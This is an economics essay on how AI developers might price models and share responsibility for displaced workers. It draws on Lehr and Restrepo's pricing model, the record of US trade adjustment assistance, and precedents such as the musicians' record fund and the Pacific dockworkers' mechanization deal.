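| Developer that wants only profit | 66 | 66 | 75 |
| Developer that wants profit and efficiency | 58 | 58 | 60 |
| Developer that wants profit, welfare and stability | 67 | 58 | 60 |
| Government that wants welfare and stability | 54 | just over 50 | 50 |

A developer that cares about profit and stability, but not the public's wider welfare, initially charges more than the profit-seeker. For workers on average pay, the formula gives about 69 cents. The price is higher when the AI replaces low-paid workers, since a given loss is a larger share of a small wage. As workers move to other occupations, this developer has fewer to protect, and its price ends up at the same 75 cents.

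### Why cheap access usually wins

In the model, the agents and the AI sell the same thing, so the agents' pay falls to the price of the AI. At launch, the profit-seeker's price of 66 cents would cut a $40,000 salary to about $26,000, while the efficiency-minded developer's price of 58 cents would cut it to about $23,000, despite that developer's kinder motives.

Lehr and Restrepo still prefer the lower price because customers gain so much from it. If their formulas are applied to the 400 agents, who together earn $16 million a year, customers gain about $5.4 million a year from the lower price, while the agents lose about $1.3 million and the developer $1.1 million.

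High prices also become a worse way of helping workers as AI spreads. At 66 cents, customers buy about two and a half hours of AI work for every hour that human agents work. Raising the price by a cent would cost customers 3.5 cents for each cent that reached an agent. The other 2.5 cents would be wasted, because lost sales would offset the higher price and leave the developer with almost no gain.

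Giving weight to inequality hardly changes the results. Cashiers are among the worst-paid workers in America, but many live with someone who earns more, and on average their households are at the 42nd percentile of income. Many of the poorest households have no earnings to lose. Lehr and Restrepo took their weights for rich and poor households from the American tax system. Making those weights ten times stronger raised the markup on AI that replaces the lowest-paid workers by only one percentage point.

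They conclude that a developer with a lot of market power serves society best by not using that power, except perhaps in the very short run. They doubt the case for taxing AI on similar grounds, since a monopolist's high price already protects workers at customers' expense.

Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, as the paper discloses. The council advises the company on AI's effects on jobs and growth (Hendrick, 2025, *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI’s Economic Impact on New Council*). An AI company would probably welcome the paper's advice to sell more AI and its doubts about taxes, but not its advice to give up profit. The assumptions deserve more attention than the algebra, which anyone can check.

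### How well the assumptions fit

Most of the customers' gain depends on the assumption that they will buy far more calls when calls are cheaper. At 58 cents, they buy more than five times as many as the agents used to handle. Demand for translation or illustration could grow that much, but few people want to call their insurer five times as often. If the number of calls stayed the same, a lower price would create no new value in the model and would only move money from the agents and the developer to the customers.

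The agents in the model also take a pay cut and keep working, whereas a real call centre would usually dismiss them. If an agent can't find other work, a higher AI price that kept her in her job would prevent her labour from being wasted, a benefit Lehr and Restrepo don't count.

They assume that workers leave a disrupted occupation at 4% a year. At that rate, about 327 of the 400 agents would still be answering calls after five years, and half would remain after 17 years. Call centre staff leave much faster, which would weaken the case for high prices. But workers who move on are no longer counted in the developer's calculation, even though Davis and von Wachter added up losses over the twenty years after people lost their jobs.

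Cheaper goods partly offset wage losses, but how much they help an agent depends on what else gets cheaper. Lehr and Restrepo assume that every household buys the same amount of each service. If $5.4 million were spread over roughly 130 million American households, each would gain about four cents, while an agent would lose more than $3,000. She gains overall only if AI also makes many other things cheaper and her own pay recovers. Cheaper goods don't count toward the developer's concern for stability, partly because people notice a pay cut more than a fall in prices.

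It is also odd that a developer that cares about stability worries less about workers when the AI gets better. If AI could do the work for 20 cents instead of 50, the profit-seeker would charge about 30 cents at launch and the agents' pay would fall by 70%. The developer that cared about stability would charge almost the same, because so many customers would be using the AI. This happens because the welfare calculation adds up dollars, so a household that loses $13,000 counts about the same as 1,300 similar households that lose $10 each. Someone who thinks a ruinous loss gives a person a special claim will reject this method, much as Sen rejected the idea that winners who could compensate the losers need not do so.

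### When developers compete

Lehr and Restrepo's advice applies to a developer that has one large market to itself. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied sales of AI models to businesses, mainly through the marketplace OpenRouter. During 2025 Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point, and the leading model usually led for only a few months. The price of using a model as good as the best of 2023 had fallen about a thousandfold.

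Lehr and Restrepo extend their model to several identical developers who compete. With four developers, the long-run price would be about 54.5 cents if they wanted only profit, and about 52 cents if they also cared about efficiency. With a single developer, the difference was 15 cents. Competition has already made AI cheap, so a developer can do little more for customers, and protecting workers becomes the main reason to depart from the market price.

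Restraint is therefore most valuable where one developer can do the least on its own. In the extension, all the developers have the same aims, but if only one of four raised its price to protect the agents, the call centre could buy from another, and the agents would gain little. Competition law also forbids the developers from agreeing to charge more.

A developer has some room to act alone, because customers evidently don't switch for every small saving. Demirer and colleagues found that most firms using several models still sent more than 90% of their work to one of them. Models that anyone may download and run cost about 90% less than comparable closed ones, but accounted for under 30% of use.

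### Releasing AI slowly

A developer could also give workers time by delaying a release, or by first releasing a model in a form that helps call-centre agents and only later letting it handle whole calls. Lehr and Restrepo's stability-minded developer does something similar by starting with a high price and selling less. They note that OpenAI and Anthropic claim to have released their more advanced models cautiously, partly to give the labour market time to adjust.

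The delays that Anthropic has explained most fully were made for security and safety reasons, not to protect jobs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's October stock-market filing that it would not slow down alone. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had done so briefly, putting off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. It had also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

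A six-week delay would be worth about $1.8 million in wages to the agents if it postponed the 400 layoffs by six weeks, but nothing if a rival's model was already good enough to replace them. Callers would also have to wait for any improvements the new system offered. A delay helps most if the agents know about it and somebody uses the time to train them or find them other jobs.

### Working out who will lose

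Klinova and Korinek (2021), in *AI and Shared Prosperity*, propose that developers assess a system's effects on workers while they are still building it. They offer seven questions, which people without training in economics can use:

1. Which workers will the system displace, and where?
2. Which workers will it create jobs for, and where?
3. Will lower prices or better quality increase sales enough for the company to need more staff?
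4. What will happen to its suppliers' workers?
5. Will competitors cut jobs?
6. Which related businesses will it disrupt?
7. How will wages change once displaced workers look for other jobs?

Klinova and Korinek give the example of a customer service chatbot. It displaces support staff in places such as the United States, India and the Philippines, and creates jobs for engineers, salespeople and product managers. The new jobs will probably be fewer than those lost, since one chatbot company can serve many clients, and most will require a degree. Cheaper support may help a business that uses the chatbot grow, but its competitors may cut staff, and the people who lose their jobs will push down pay in other unskilled work. Klinova and Korinek expect inequality to rise. They are slightly less worried about driverless grocery vans, because some of the displaced drivers could pack orders instead.

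They argue that this is the developer's job by comparing displacement to pollution. A company should cut its carbon emissions even if no tax makes it do so, and they think a developer should likewise take account of disrupted lives that its prices don't reflect. Most of what a worker loses in wages is saved by someone else, so the comparison is stronger for broken families and damaged communities than for lost pay.

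The questions show the likely direction of each effect but not its size. Klinova and Korinek admit that predictions are especially uncertain for basic research that could lead to many different products. A developer of a general-purpose model has that problem, while the vendor that turns the model into a phone system can answer the questions much better. But a developer that markets its model to call centres knows enough to try to answer them.

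The Partnership on AI, a non-profit group that includes AI companies, asks developers in its *Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity* to commit publicly to disclosing severe risks to jobs, and to pay workers who might be affected for helping to assess those risks. The guidelines also count people who might have entered the occupation, so a 23-year-old looking for her first job would have a say. The developer should have a plan for each risk, such as changing the product or compensating people. If no plan would work, the developer has a strong reason to change what it is building.

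The guidelines also recommend extra precautions where workers have little legal protection or bargaining power, including contract terms and checks on customers. A developer might therefore sell to a call centre in Copenhagen on its usual terms but require one in Ohio to consult its staff and give them several months' notice. This seems more practical than charging a high price, because it helps the workers directly and customers that already planned to treat their staff decently would lose little by agreeing. Other customers could still go to a competitor to avoid the requirements.

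In August 2023 Klinova and Korinek, who had contributed to the guidelines, wrote in a Brookings commentary, *Unleashing possibilities, ignoring risks*, that as far as they knew, AI companies' "responsible AI" practices did not yet cover the risk to jobs. Developers have since published far more about work. Anthropic's *Economics* page describes an index that tracks how people use its AI across the economy, and Google published a similar study of its Gemini models in 2026. These studies mostly measure what people do with AI after its release, whereas Klinova and Korinek wanted predictions about particular products, early enough to change the products.

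### Tools that help workers

The guidelines tell developers to build systems that complement workers, especially low-paid ones. By their definition, an AI complements workers if employers want more of them when the AI gets cheaper, and replaces them if employers want fewer. A tool sold as an assistant can still replace workers. If a system that prompts call-centre agents during calls lets each of 1,000 agents handle 10% more calls, the centre needs only about 910 of them unless the number of calls grows. Klinova and Korinek make the same point about tools that "augment" people.

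Developers can also influence how customers use a general-purpose model. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Amodei thought AI companies should steer businesses towards doing more with the same number of people, rather than the same work with fewer. He thought this might "buy us some time", but that any competitive AI company would have to serve both kinds of customer. Anthropic was "actively thinking about this".

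In September, Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, said his team was testing whether the company could steer its technology towards assisting workers. "I don't actually know if it's possible or not," he said, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026). When the economist Jason Furman asked whether a model that replaced his research assistant would count as helping or displacing, McCrory said it would help Furman and displace the assistant. McCrory also wants to measure how the company's decisions trade public benefit against commercial gain. That is closer than usage statistics to the assessment Klinova and Korinek proposed.

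### Warning people early

Developers have done the most about advance warning. Amodei says he talks about job losses to give governments and businesses the best chance to adapt, Huamani (2026) reported in June in *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact*. The $200 million will pay for research trials and for evaluating policies that might help. In September Anthropic published three scenarios for the American economy in 2030. Output rises in all three, but faster automation could leave office workers with flat wages or without jobs, according to Open Magazine's *AI Could Boost US Economy but Squeeze Jobs and Wages, Anthropic Warns*.

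People at AI companies expect much faster change than other workers do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), published for Anthropic, reports that more than half of the company's staff thought that by 2030 AI could take over at least four-fifths of their current work. Only 5% of American workers thought this of their own jobs. Part of the gap must come from differences in the work itself, since Anthropic employs many programmers and the survey of Americans included people whose jobs are mostly physical. But if the staff are even partly right, many workers are planning around a mistaken view of the future, and the developer has a good reason to tell them so.

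General warnings may encourage the kind of early hiring freeze that Humlum and Vestergaard suspected in Denmark. A call-centre agent also learns little from hearing that office work is at risk. She needs to know that her own employer has bought a system that will answer most of its calls by next summer. The vendor and the call centre know this, but the developer may not.

Companies also have to tell investors about their risks before selling shares. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing says little about risks to everyone else and argues that AI needs a second prospectus. One written for the public could list the occupations the developer was selling into and how much payroll its customers hoped to save. That would be more useful to the agents than a forecast for 2030.

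Even a precise warning doesn't replace lost wages or retrain workers. In May 2026 Amodei and Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, both supported some form of help with lost wages and government-funded retraining, according to Fortune (2026). Dimon's model was trade adjustment assistance, the American programme for workers who lose their jobs to imports.

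## What did trade adjustment assistance do for displaced workers?

Jamie Dimon sees trade adjustment assistance (TAA) as a model for responding to AI. Leibenluft (2026, *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*) notes that officials, members of Congress and AI companies have recommended it too, often with little thought about what had worked. TAA offered extra income and free training. The best evidence suggests that it helped the people who used it, but most workers who lost their jobs to trade never used it.

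### Sixty years of stopping and starting

In January 1962 President John F. Kennedy asked Congress for the power to cut tariffs in negotiations with Europe. He estimated that a sharp rise in imports might hurt fewer than one worker in 200, but he wrote that the government had an obligation to "those who suffer as a result of national trade policy". The House Committee on Ways and Means printed his message in *Trade Expansion Act of 1962* (1962). He compared the obligation to the government's help for people returning from military service and for factories that had switched to war production and back.

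The idea of trade adjustment assistance came from the steelworkers' union, whose president proposed it to a government commission in 1954 and lost the vote 16 to 1. Congress adopted it in 1962, but required workers to show that imports resulting from a trade agreement were the major cause of their job loss. For more than six years, officials approved none of the 26 petitions they received.

Congress loosened the eligibility test for trade adjustment assistance in 1974, and officials approved 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981. Ronald Reagan's administration then cut the payments and applied the rules more strictly. The approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in 1981 and 1982. Far fewer people applied after that, and one expert whom Leibenluft quotes suspected many workers thought the programme no longer existed.

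Congress later expanded the program mostly when a president needed votes for a trade deal, as with the North American Free Trade Agreement in the 1990s and the trade bill of 2002. The largest expansion came during the recession in 2009, when Congress covered service workers for the first time. Officials certified about 280,000 workers as eligible for assistance in the next fiscal year.

Congress last renewed trade adjustment assistance in 2015, and only temporarily. On July 1, 2022, the Department of Labor had to stop approving petitions, although people already in the programme kept their benefits (Congressional Research Service, *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers*, 2023). By December 2024, 995 petitions covering 150,058 workers were pending, and the law barred officials from investigating any of them (*Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination*,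 2024). The second Trump administration has proposed ending the programme permanently. The *TAA Modernization Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Linda Sánchez, would bring back the rules of June 2021.

### Proving that imports took the job

Workers qualified as a group. Three or more of them could file a petition, as could their employer, their union or a state career centre. An investigator at the Department of Labor in Washington then checked whether imports had cut the employer's sales, the employer had moved production abroad, or the employer was a supplier or customer of a firm affected in either way. The investigator could demand confidential records from the company. Under the later rules, imports had to have "contributed importantly" to the layoffs but did not have to be the main cause. A successful petition covered everyone laid off from the site within a window of about three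 years, regardless of who had filed it.

If the call centre had moved the work of its 400 agents to Manila in 2016, their petition for trade adjustment assistance would probably have succeeded. Each agent could have claimed tuition for a training course. While she trained full time, she could have collected weekly payments equal to her unemployment benefit, for up to 130 weeks including the weeks on unemployment benefit. The programme also helped with the cost of moving, and a tax credit covered 72.5% of health insurance premiums.

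Call-centre agents who lost their jobs to a machine could not get trade adjustment assistance (TAA), only ordinary unemployment insurance, which usually lasts 26 weeks. In 2005, agents whose jobs moved abroad were also limited to unemployment insurance, because TAA then covered only people who made goods.

### Did retraining pay?

In *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program*, a study for the Department of Labor, Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues (2012) tried to measure what the programme achieved. They couldn't run a randomised trial because the law entitled every approved worker to help, so they matched participants in 26 states, most of whom had lost their jobs in 2005 or 2006, with unemployed factory workers from the same areas who were not eligible. The two groups were similar in age, schooling, health, past pay, years in the job and many other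 respects. Interviewers spoke to both groups about two and a half years after the job loss and again nearly two years later.

About 66% of TAA participants got training, compared with 27% of the matched workers, and they spent an average of 49 weeks on it, compared with 6. The table shows what happened to their work and pay, in 2006 dollars.

| Year after claiming unemployment benefit | Participants' earnings | Matched workers' earnings | Participants' weeks in work | Matched workers' weeks in work |
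|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $3,053 | $15,728 | 6.0 | 25.5 |
| Second | $9,574 | $22,561 | 18.9 | 37.8 |
| Third | $13,548 | $20,999 | 28.1 | 37.1 |
| Fourth | $15,917 | $19,189 | 33.0 | 35.0 |

Over the four years, participants earned about $37,000 less, and the extra benefits didn't make up the difference. Of those who had trained for an occupation and were employed in the fourth year, only 37% worked in it.

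A companion report, D'Amico and Schochet's *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (2012), estimated that participants would have to earn $2,124 a year more than the matched workers, from the fifth year until retirement, to be better off financially. It put the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant. The Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* cited that cost in arguing that Congress should let the programme expire, and noted that the workers bore half of it. But D'Amico and Schochet also thought that TAA's benefits would exceed its costs if it had made free-trade laws even modestly easier to pass.

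Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, reached a much more favourable result. The Department of Labor assigns each petition to an investigator, and some investigators approve far more than others, so two similar groups of laid-off workers could get different decisions. Hyman used these differences to compare about 300,000 workers, following their pay in census records for years before and after the layoffs.

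Workers gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained. Ten years later, those with approved petitions had earned about $50,000 more in total than those without. About a third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from more time in work. The advantage shrank each year, and after ten years the two groups had the same annual income. Hyman estimated the return on the training, benefits and lost earnings at between zero and 9.1% a year, and considered this a cautious estimate.

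The studies' results differ partly because Schochet and colleagues could follow people for only four years. Many participants spent two of those years training and then looked for work in the worst recession since the 1930s, whereas many of the matched workers had found jobs before it began. Among people who claimed unemployment benefit in 2006 or later, both groups faced the recession, and TAA made no difference to earnings in the fourth year.

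Matching may also have made the programme look worse than it was. Someone who finds a job in a month doesn't need TAA, so the participants probably included many people who had already looked for work and failed. More than 80% of them used up their ordinary unemployment benefit, compared with about 45% of the matched workers. When the researchers compared only people who had used it up, the gap in fourth-year earnings disappeared. But the offer of paid training may itself have persuaded some people to stop looking for work until their benefit ran out, so the researchers treated the two results as the lower and upper limits of the true effect.

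Hyman's method avoids this problem, since an investigator's leniency is unrelated to how employable a worker is. That makes it the better evidence, but it has limits. The data cover 24 states and the District of Columbia, leaving out Michigan and Ohio, and mostly describe standalone factories in rural areas. The result also applies most directly to borderline petitions, because a strong case would have succeeded with any investigator.

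### Paying people to take a worse job

Retraining makes less sense for older workers, so from 2002 TAA also offered wage insurance to those aged 50 and over. It paid half the difference between their old and new pay for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000 in total. A worker who lost a $40,000 job and took one at $30,000 would have received $5,000 a year.

*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared people just above the age limit for wage insurance with people just below it, who should have had similar prospects. According to Leibenluft's summary, those who could get the insurance were 8% to 17% more likely to have a job during the first two years, and earned $18,000 more over four years. Most of the gain came from returning to work sooner. Hyman and colleagues also found that the programme brought the government more revenue than it cost, even on conservative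 assumptions.

This is the strongest evidence for any part of TAA, probably because wage insurance rewards people for taking a job, whereas the income payments for trainees stop when they find work. But the evidence applies mainly to people around the age of 50, and a younger worker might do better to spend a year learning something new. Few participants used wage insurance, only 11% in fiscal year 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service.

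### The workers it missed

After China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, its exports to the United States grew very quickly. Leibenluft reports that economists have estimated this growth eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs. Between 2004 and 2006, trade adjustment assistance covered about 130,000 workers a year, including those who had lost their jobs to imports from countries other than China, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training.

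Trade adjustment assistance (TAA) made little difference, according to *The China Syndrome* (2013), in which David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compare areas that faced different amounts of Chinese competition. Where imports rose by an extra $1,000 per worker, government benefits rose by about $58 a year for each resident. TAA accounted for 23 cents of that and disability insurance for more than $8. Some people who could have retrained seem to have left work altogether and gone on disability insurance, which few people ever come off.

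The country could have afforded to help displaced workers. If consumers gained about $411,000 for each job that Chinese trade displaced, as Jaravel and Sager estimated, they could have paid every displaced worker $100,000 and kept three-quarters of the gain. Kaldor's test requires only that such compensation be possible, and most of those who lost from the China trade never received it.

### Why trade and not machines?

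An agent who loses her job to Manila and one who loses it to software both still have rent to pay, but Kennedy's message suggests a reason for treating them differently. The government chose to cut tariffs because the country as a whole would gain, and it knew that some workers would lose their jobs. People who benefit from such a decision owe something to the few it harms. In the Congressional Record in 1962, Senator Edmund Muskie likewise described a federal responsibility where an injury was "traceable to national trade policy". No legislature voted to replace the 400 agents with software, so on this view the public has no special obligation to them.

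The message also contains a good objection to this reasoning. Kennedy told Congress that for most firms, adjusting to imports would be no harder than adjusting to ordinary changes in taste or domestic competition. If the losses are the same, it is hard to see why only those caused by imports deserve compensation. He even mentioned city workers displaced by new technology, but only as people who would benefit from jobs created by exports.

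Politics probably explains the difference better. *Trade Adjustment Assistance Under the U.S. Trade Act of 1974* (1980) lists the programme's three aims as easing workers' transition, compensating them, and reducing the political pressure for protection. A president who wants lower tariffs needs votes from representatives whose constituents may lose their jobs, whereas a company can automate without anyone's vote. Leibenluft reports that in the 2004 election the governing party lost more votes over jobs lost to foreign competition than over other job losses, especially where officials had rejected more TAA claims.

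In a 2008 New York Times article, *What to Expect When You're Free Trading*, the economist Steven Landsburg denied that displaced workers have any claim to compensation. He argued that nobody thinks you must compensate your pharmacist when you find the same shampoo cheaper online, or your landlord when you move to a cheaper flat. A country that buys cheaper goods from abroad, he wrote, is doing the same thing on a larger scale. He also thought it churlish for workers to complain about trade when it had raised them above subsistence all their lives. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wrote that trade adjustment assistance rests on "dubious moral foundations".

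Landsburg anticipated the reply that workers had relied on tariffs when they chose their trades. If a school cracks down on bullying, he said, it doesn't have to compensate the bullies for the skills they built up. He compared tariffs to bullying because they use force to make shoppers pay more.

The comparison with bullies is unfair, because a bully does wrong and a machinist in a protected factory has only taken a lawful job. Landsburg's comparison with shoppers is a stronger objection to TAA. One can reply that shoppers may spend their money as they like, whereas a government has to justify its laws to everyone who lives under them, including those who lose. But governments routinely change laws without compensating the losers, just as a town that builds a bypass doesn't usually pay the petrol station on the old road.

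Most plausibly, a government owes compensation when its decision imposes a large, predictable loss on a few people. That covers a steelworker who can't find comparable work, but not a pharmacist who sells slightly less shampoo. It would cover a petrol station owner who lost business to a new bypass only if the loss ruined him. Under this standard, there is less reason to limit compensation to losses from trade. A government that encourages automation, knowing whom it will hurt, is in a similar position, and American tax law does encourage it by taxing labour more heavily than software.

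Politicians and researchers have proposed removing the distinction between workers displaced by trade and other displaced workers. Before the programme lapsed, Senator Gary Peters wanted to extend it to workers displaced by automation, according to Andrew Dunn, a Harvard law student writing for the blog OnLabor. The Century Foundation, a think tank, proposed covering jobs lost to trade, technology and major changes in government policy. In 1973, President Nixon suggested the simpler solution of phasing out TAA and paying better unemployment benefits to everyone.

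None of this gives developers a special duty. Kennedy's argument puts the debt on the public because the public's representatives made the decision. An importer that took advantage of a lower tariff did not incur that debt, and neither does a developer that sells software under current tax rules. Anyone who wants the developer to pay needs a further argument, such as that it gained more than others or pushed for those rules.

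### What AI displacement would make harder

The biggest mistake of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) was making workers prove why they had lost their jobs. Trade at least leaves evidence, such as customs records and factories in Mexico. Even so, investigators disagreed so much about similar cases that Hyman could treat their decisions as almost random.

Proving the cause of a layoff would be harder with AI, because even the employer may not know which of the 400 layoffs the new system caused, and it could have reasons to misreport them. Dunn notes that New York now asks companies to tick a box on their layoff notices if AI was the cause. This helps with counting AI layoffs, but a worker's benefits shouldn't depend on whether a manager ticked the box. The 23-year-old who was never hired would have no layoff to investigate.

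Requiring proof of cause makes sense in a lawsuit because it identifies who must pay. Taxpayers always funded TAA, so the requirement served only to exclude other unemployed people. The Century Foundation's plan would make proof easier with an official list of occupations that technology has affected. Leibenluft would go further and give most help to everyone who loses a job, adding extra for people with unusual difficulties. He thinks it would be perverse to treat a well-paid worker displaced by AI much more generously than a low-paid one who lost her job for another reason. A universal scheme costs more, and some of its money goes to people who would have found work quickly anyway, but TAA's record suggests that these are smaller problems than those created by requiring proof of cause.

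Approval did not guarantee that workers got help. D'Amico and Schochet found that about half of eligible workers received a significant service, and only about half of those took training that TAA paid for. According to Hyman, officials approved petitions covering roughly 5 million workers between 1974 and 2016, while the U.S. Department of Labor says the programme had helped more than 2.5 million by 2022. Some of the workers who went without help had found jobs and didn't need it, but others didn't know what was on offer or couldn't find a course worth taking.

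Help also came late. About 27% of participants had claimed unemployment benefit more than 90 days before they became eligible for TAA, and Leibenluft says some workers waited years. Long spells out of work damage later earnings, so delay made the original harm worse. Dunn suggests enrolling people automatically when their employer gives notice of a mass layoff. The call centre's agents could then start training while still on the payroll.

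Choosing what to train displaced workers for is harder than it was in 2005. Between 2001 and 2007, the most common target occupations for TAA trainees included office clerk, transcribing-machine operator, medical assistant and nursing aide. Language models can now do much of the work of the first two. Hyman suspects that the gains from training faded because the skills went out of date, since the gains lasted longer in states where people trained for longer. AI may make training go out of date even sooner. Wage insurance doesn't require guessing which skills will last, but it works only if workers can find other jobs.

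Finally, taxpayers paid for TAA, and the companies that imported the goods contributed nothing extra. In 1974 Congress created a trust fund that would have grown with imports, but no administration ever put it into operation. General taxation wasn't obviously unfair, because shoppers kept much of the gain from cheap imports and most shoppers pay taxes. But it made TAA compete with other federal spending, so its funding depended on each year's politics rather than on how many people had lost their jobs. Leibenluft suggests reviving the trust fund for AI, with taxes on those who profit most from the technology. Without such a change, a developer that recommends TAA as the model is recommending a programme to which it would contribute no more than any other taxpayer.

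## When have companies paid the workers their machines replaced?

Taxpayers funded trade adjustment assistance, but in a few industries companies have paid displaced workers, usually where the workers could stop them from using new machines. The closest precedent for charging an AI developer is the American record industry during the Second World War, where musicians could stop companies from making the records that displaced them.

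### A fee on every record

Many American musicians lost their jobs to recorded music. Cinemas dismissed their orchestras when films got soundtracks, and radio stations filled much of their airtime with records. James Petrillo, president of the American Federation of Musicians, had no legal way to stop the stations from playing records, because a court had ruled that limits on the commercial use of records were unenforceable. But by 1942 his union included almost every professional instrumentalist, and record companies needed instrumentalists to make new records. He forbade union members to record from August 1 that year (Leiter, 1953, *The Musicians and Petrillo*).

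In February 1943 the union proposed that the companies pay a fee on each record into a fund for unemployed musicians. The companies refused, objecting that they had never employed those musicians. A developer might make the same objection about the 400 call centre agents. The record companies could wait because they had stockpiled recordings and a wartime shortage of shellac limited how many records they could press. Decca gave in that September. In October 1944 Petrillo turned down President Roosevelt's request to end the ban. Columbia and RCA Victor gave in the next month, by which time Decca was recording almost all the new tunes and they risked losing their stars to it.

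About 600 companies eventually signed. They paid from a quarter of a cent on a 35-cent record to five cents on a two-dollar one, and 2.5% of the price of anything more expensive. The Music Performance Trust Fund's own history (2022) instead gives a flat 2.5% of sales. By the end of 1947 the companies had paid more than $4.5 million. The union first divided the money among its local branches at $10.43 per member, with less for some members in the three largest cities. The branches used it to hire their members for free concerts, and the musicians gave nearly 19,000 performances in three years, in places such as schools and veterans' hospitals.

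The record companies were in the position of AI developers, and the radio stations that used records instead of bands were in the position of call centres that use AI instead of staff. The stations paid nothing extra, since the price of records didn't rise. About 80% of records went to homes, 19% to jukeboxes and only 1% to radio stations, so most of the fee came from records that the union had no objection to. The fee was a crude way to charge for displacement, but it was easy to collect because nobody had to prove which record had put which musician out of work. A government panel had even concluded that radio hadn't displaced live musicians at all.

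The union justified the fee by comparing records with coal. People burn a lump of coal once, so mining it doesn't put miners out of work, but they can play a record many times, so musicians who make records help to displace themselves. A translator of novels whose work was used to train a language model could make the same argument. She would have a stronger complaint than the musicians, who had at least agreed to record and earned a wage for it.

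### Who got the musicians' money?

In 1947 Congress passed the Taft-Hartley Act, which barred employers from making such payments directly to a union. Petrillo banned recording again for most of 1948, and the companies then agreed to pay a new fund with an independent trustee, who could hire instrumentalists whether or not they belonged to the union. According to the American Federation of Musicians, the original fund became the largest single employer of live musicians in the world when it began paying out in 1947.

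Many of the musicians the two funds paid had not lost a job to records. *Another Take on James Petrillo* (Berliner 2016) reports that about 179,000 people shared about $2.1 million in one year of the mid-1950s, an average of $11.60 each, and that most of them earned their living outside music. *For the Record* (Burlingame 1997) describes many of them as dentists, shopkeepers and machinists who occasionally played an instrument. Both accounts side with the recording musicians, who hated the fund, and the musicians' own association published Burlingame's book. But Leiter, who was much more sympathetic to Petrillo, also reported complaints that the union's branches didn't always hire the unemployed.

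The recording musicians had good reason to hate the fund. The companies paid into it, but the musicians bore part of the cost. In 1954 they won a 10% pay rise, and Petrillo sent all of it to the fund. The next year he also sent the fund the $25 that film musicians had received whenever a studio sold one of their films to television.

Employers also found ways to avoid the charge. Petrillo demanded 5% of a television programme's budget, or $2,500 on a $50,000 show, before a producer could hire any musicians. By 1955, four-fifths of filmed television shows used stock music recorded abroad.

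Hollywood's film musicians voted 580 to 484 in 1958 to let a rival union represent them, Time reported. They returned to the federation in 1961, after it promised to give half of the fund's income from record sales to the musicians who had played on the records.

The Music Performance Trust Fund still exists, and companies now pay into it for streaming as well as discs. Its *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025) lists 4,728 performances and about $4.6 million in grants, with three companies supplying about 97% of the industry's contributions. Variety's *Music Trust Fund Allocations Soaring* (1956) put the coming year's spending at nearly $4 million. Adjusted for inflation, the fund now spends about a tenth of that.

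### Buying out the rules on the docks

Dockworkers on the Pacific coast had spent decades winning rules that protected their jobs by limiting the weight of each load and setting how many men had to work on it. In a typical crew of eight, four might work while the other four drank coffee and played cards, according to Carlsson's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*.

The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) let dock employers on the Pacific coast bring in machines, use smaller gangs and refuse to hire men they didn't need. In return, the employers agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years, on top of $1.5 million already set aside, for a total of $29 million. Part of the money guaranteed a minimum weekly income to dockers who lost hours because of the new methods, but not to those who lost hours because trade was slack.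 The rest paid for benefits such as early retirement, and men over 62 could leave with $7,920. If the union broke the agreement by striking, the employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day.

Carlsson, a critic of the deal, puts the industry's savings at about $200 million, so the workers got roughly a seventh. Trade boomed during the Vietnam War, so the income guarantee was hardly needed. By 1966 the fund had $13 million left over, and the union voted to give each of the 10,000 full-time dockers a $1,200 bonus. About two-fifths of the employers' payments went to bonuses for men who still had jobs.

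The next contract raised the retirement payment to $13,000 and dropped the income guarantee, just before container ships took away much of the work. In 1971 the dockers began a strike that closed the ports for 134 days, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969–July 1975* (1974). They won a guarantee of 36 hours' pay a week, or 18 for workers on probation. To help pay for it, the employers agreed to a tax of $1 a ton on containers that other workers had packed near the ports. Within months a federal judge ruled the tax illegal, after firms that used members of a rival union to pack containers complained.

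The dockers who had jobs in 1960 did well. Lincoln Fairley, the union's former research director, wrote in a 1979 passage quoted by Air Freight News that nobody had been laid off and earnings had risen. But the number of dockers, clerks and foremen fell from about 16,400 in 1958 to 11,400 in 1975, mostly because employers didn't replace people who left. The 1960 agreement covered only "fully registered" men, so it gave nothing to casual workers or to anyone who might have joined later. More than a third of the union's members voted against it. One of them, the writer Eric Hoffer, said his generation had "no right to give away, or sell for money" conditions it had inherited. In the jobs that remain, full-time registered workers earned an average of $243,000 in 2024, according to *Contract Highlights*, published by the employers' Pacific Maritime Association.

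The employers paid the dockers because the dockers' contract contained work rules that the employers could not simply ignore and had to buy out. The deal therefore doesn't show that employers owe something to anyone a machine replaces. The dockers are closer to the cabin owner, whose furniture the backpacker burned, than to the hiker who found the inn full. The 400 agents have no such work rules for their employer to buy out.

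In 1958 New York's dockers refused to handle containers that non-union workers had packed elsewhere. Two years later, arbitrators ordered the port's employers to pay a royalty of between 35 cents and $1 on each ton of container cargo, depending on how much of the ship had been fitted out for containers. Dockers later accepted gangs of 17 men instead of 20 in return for a guaranteed 1,600 hours' pay a year.

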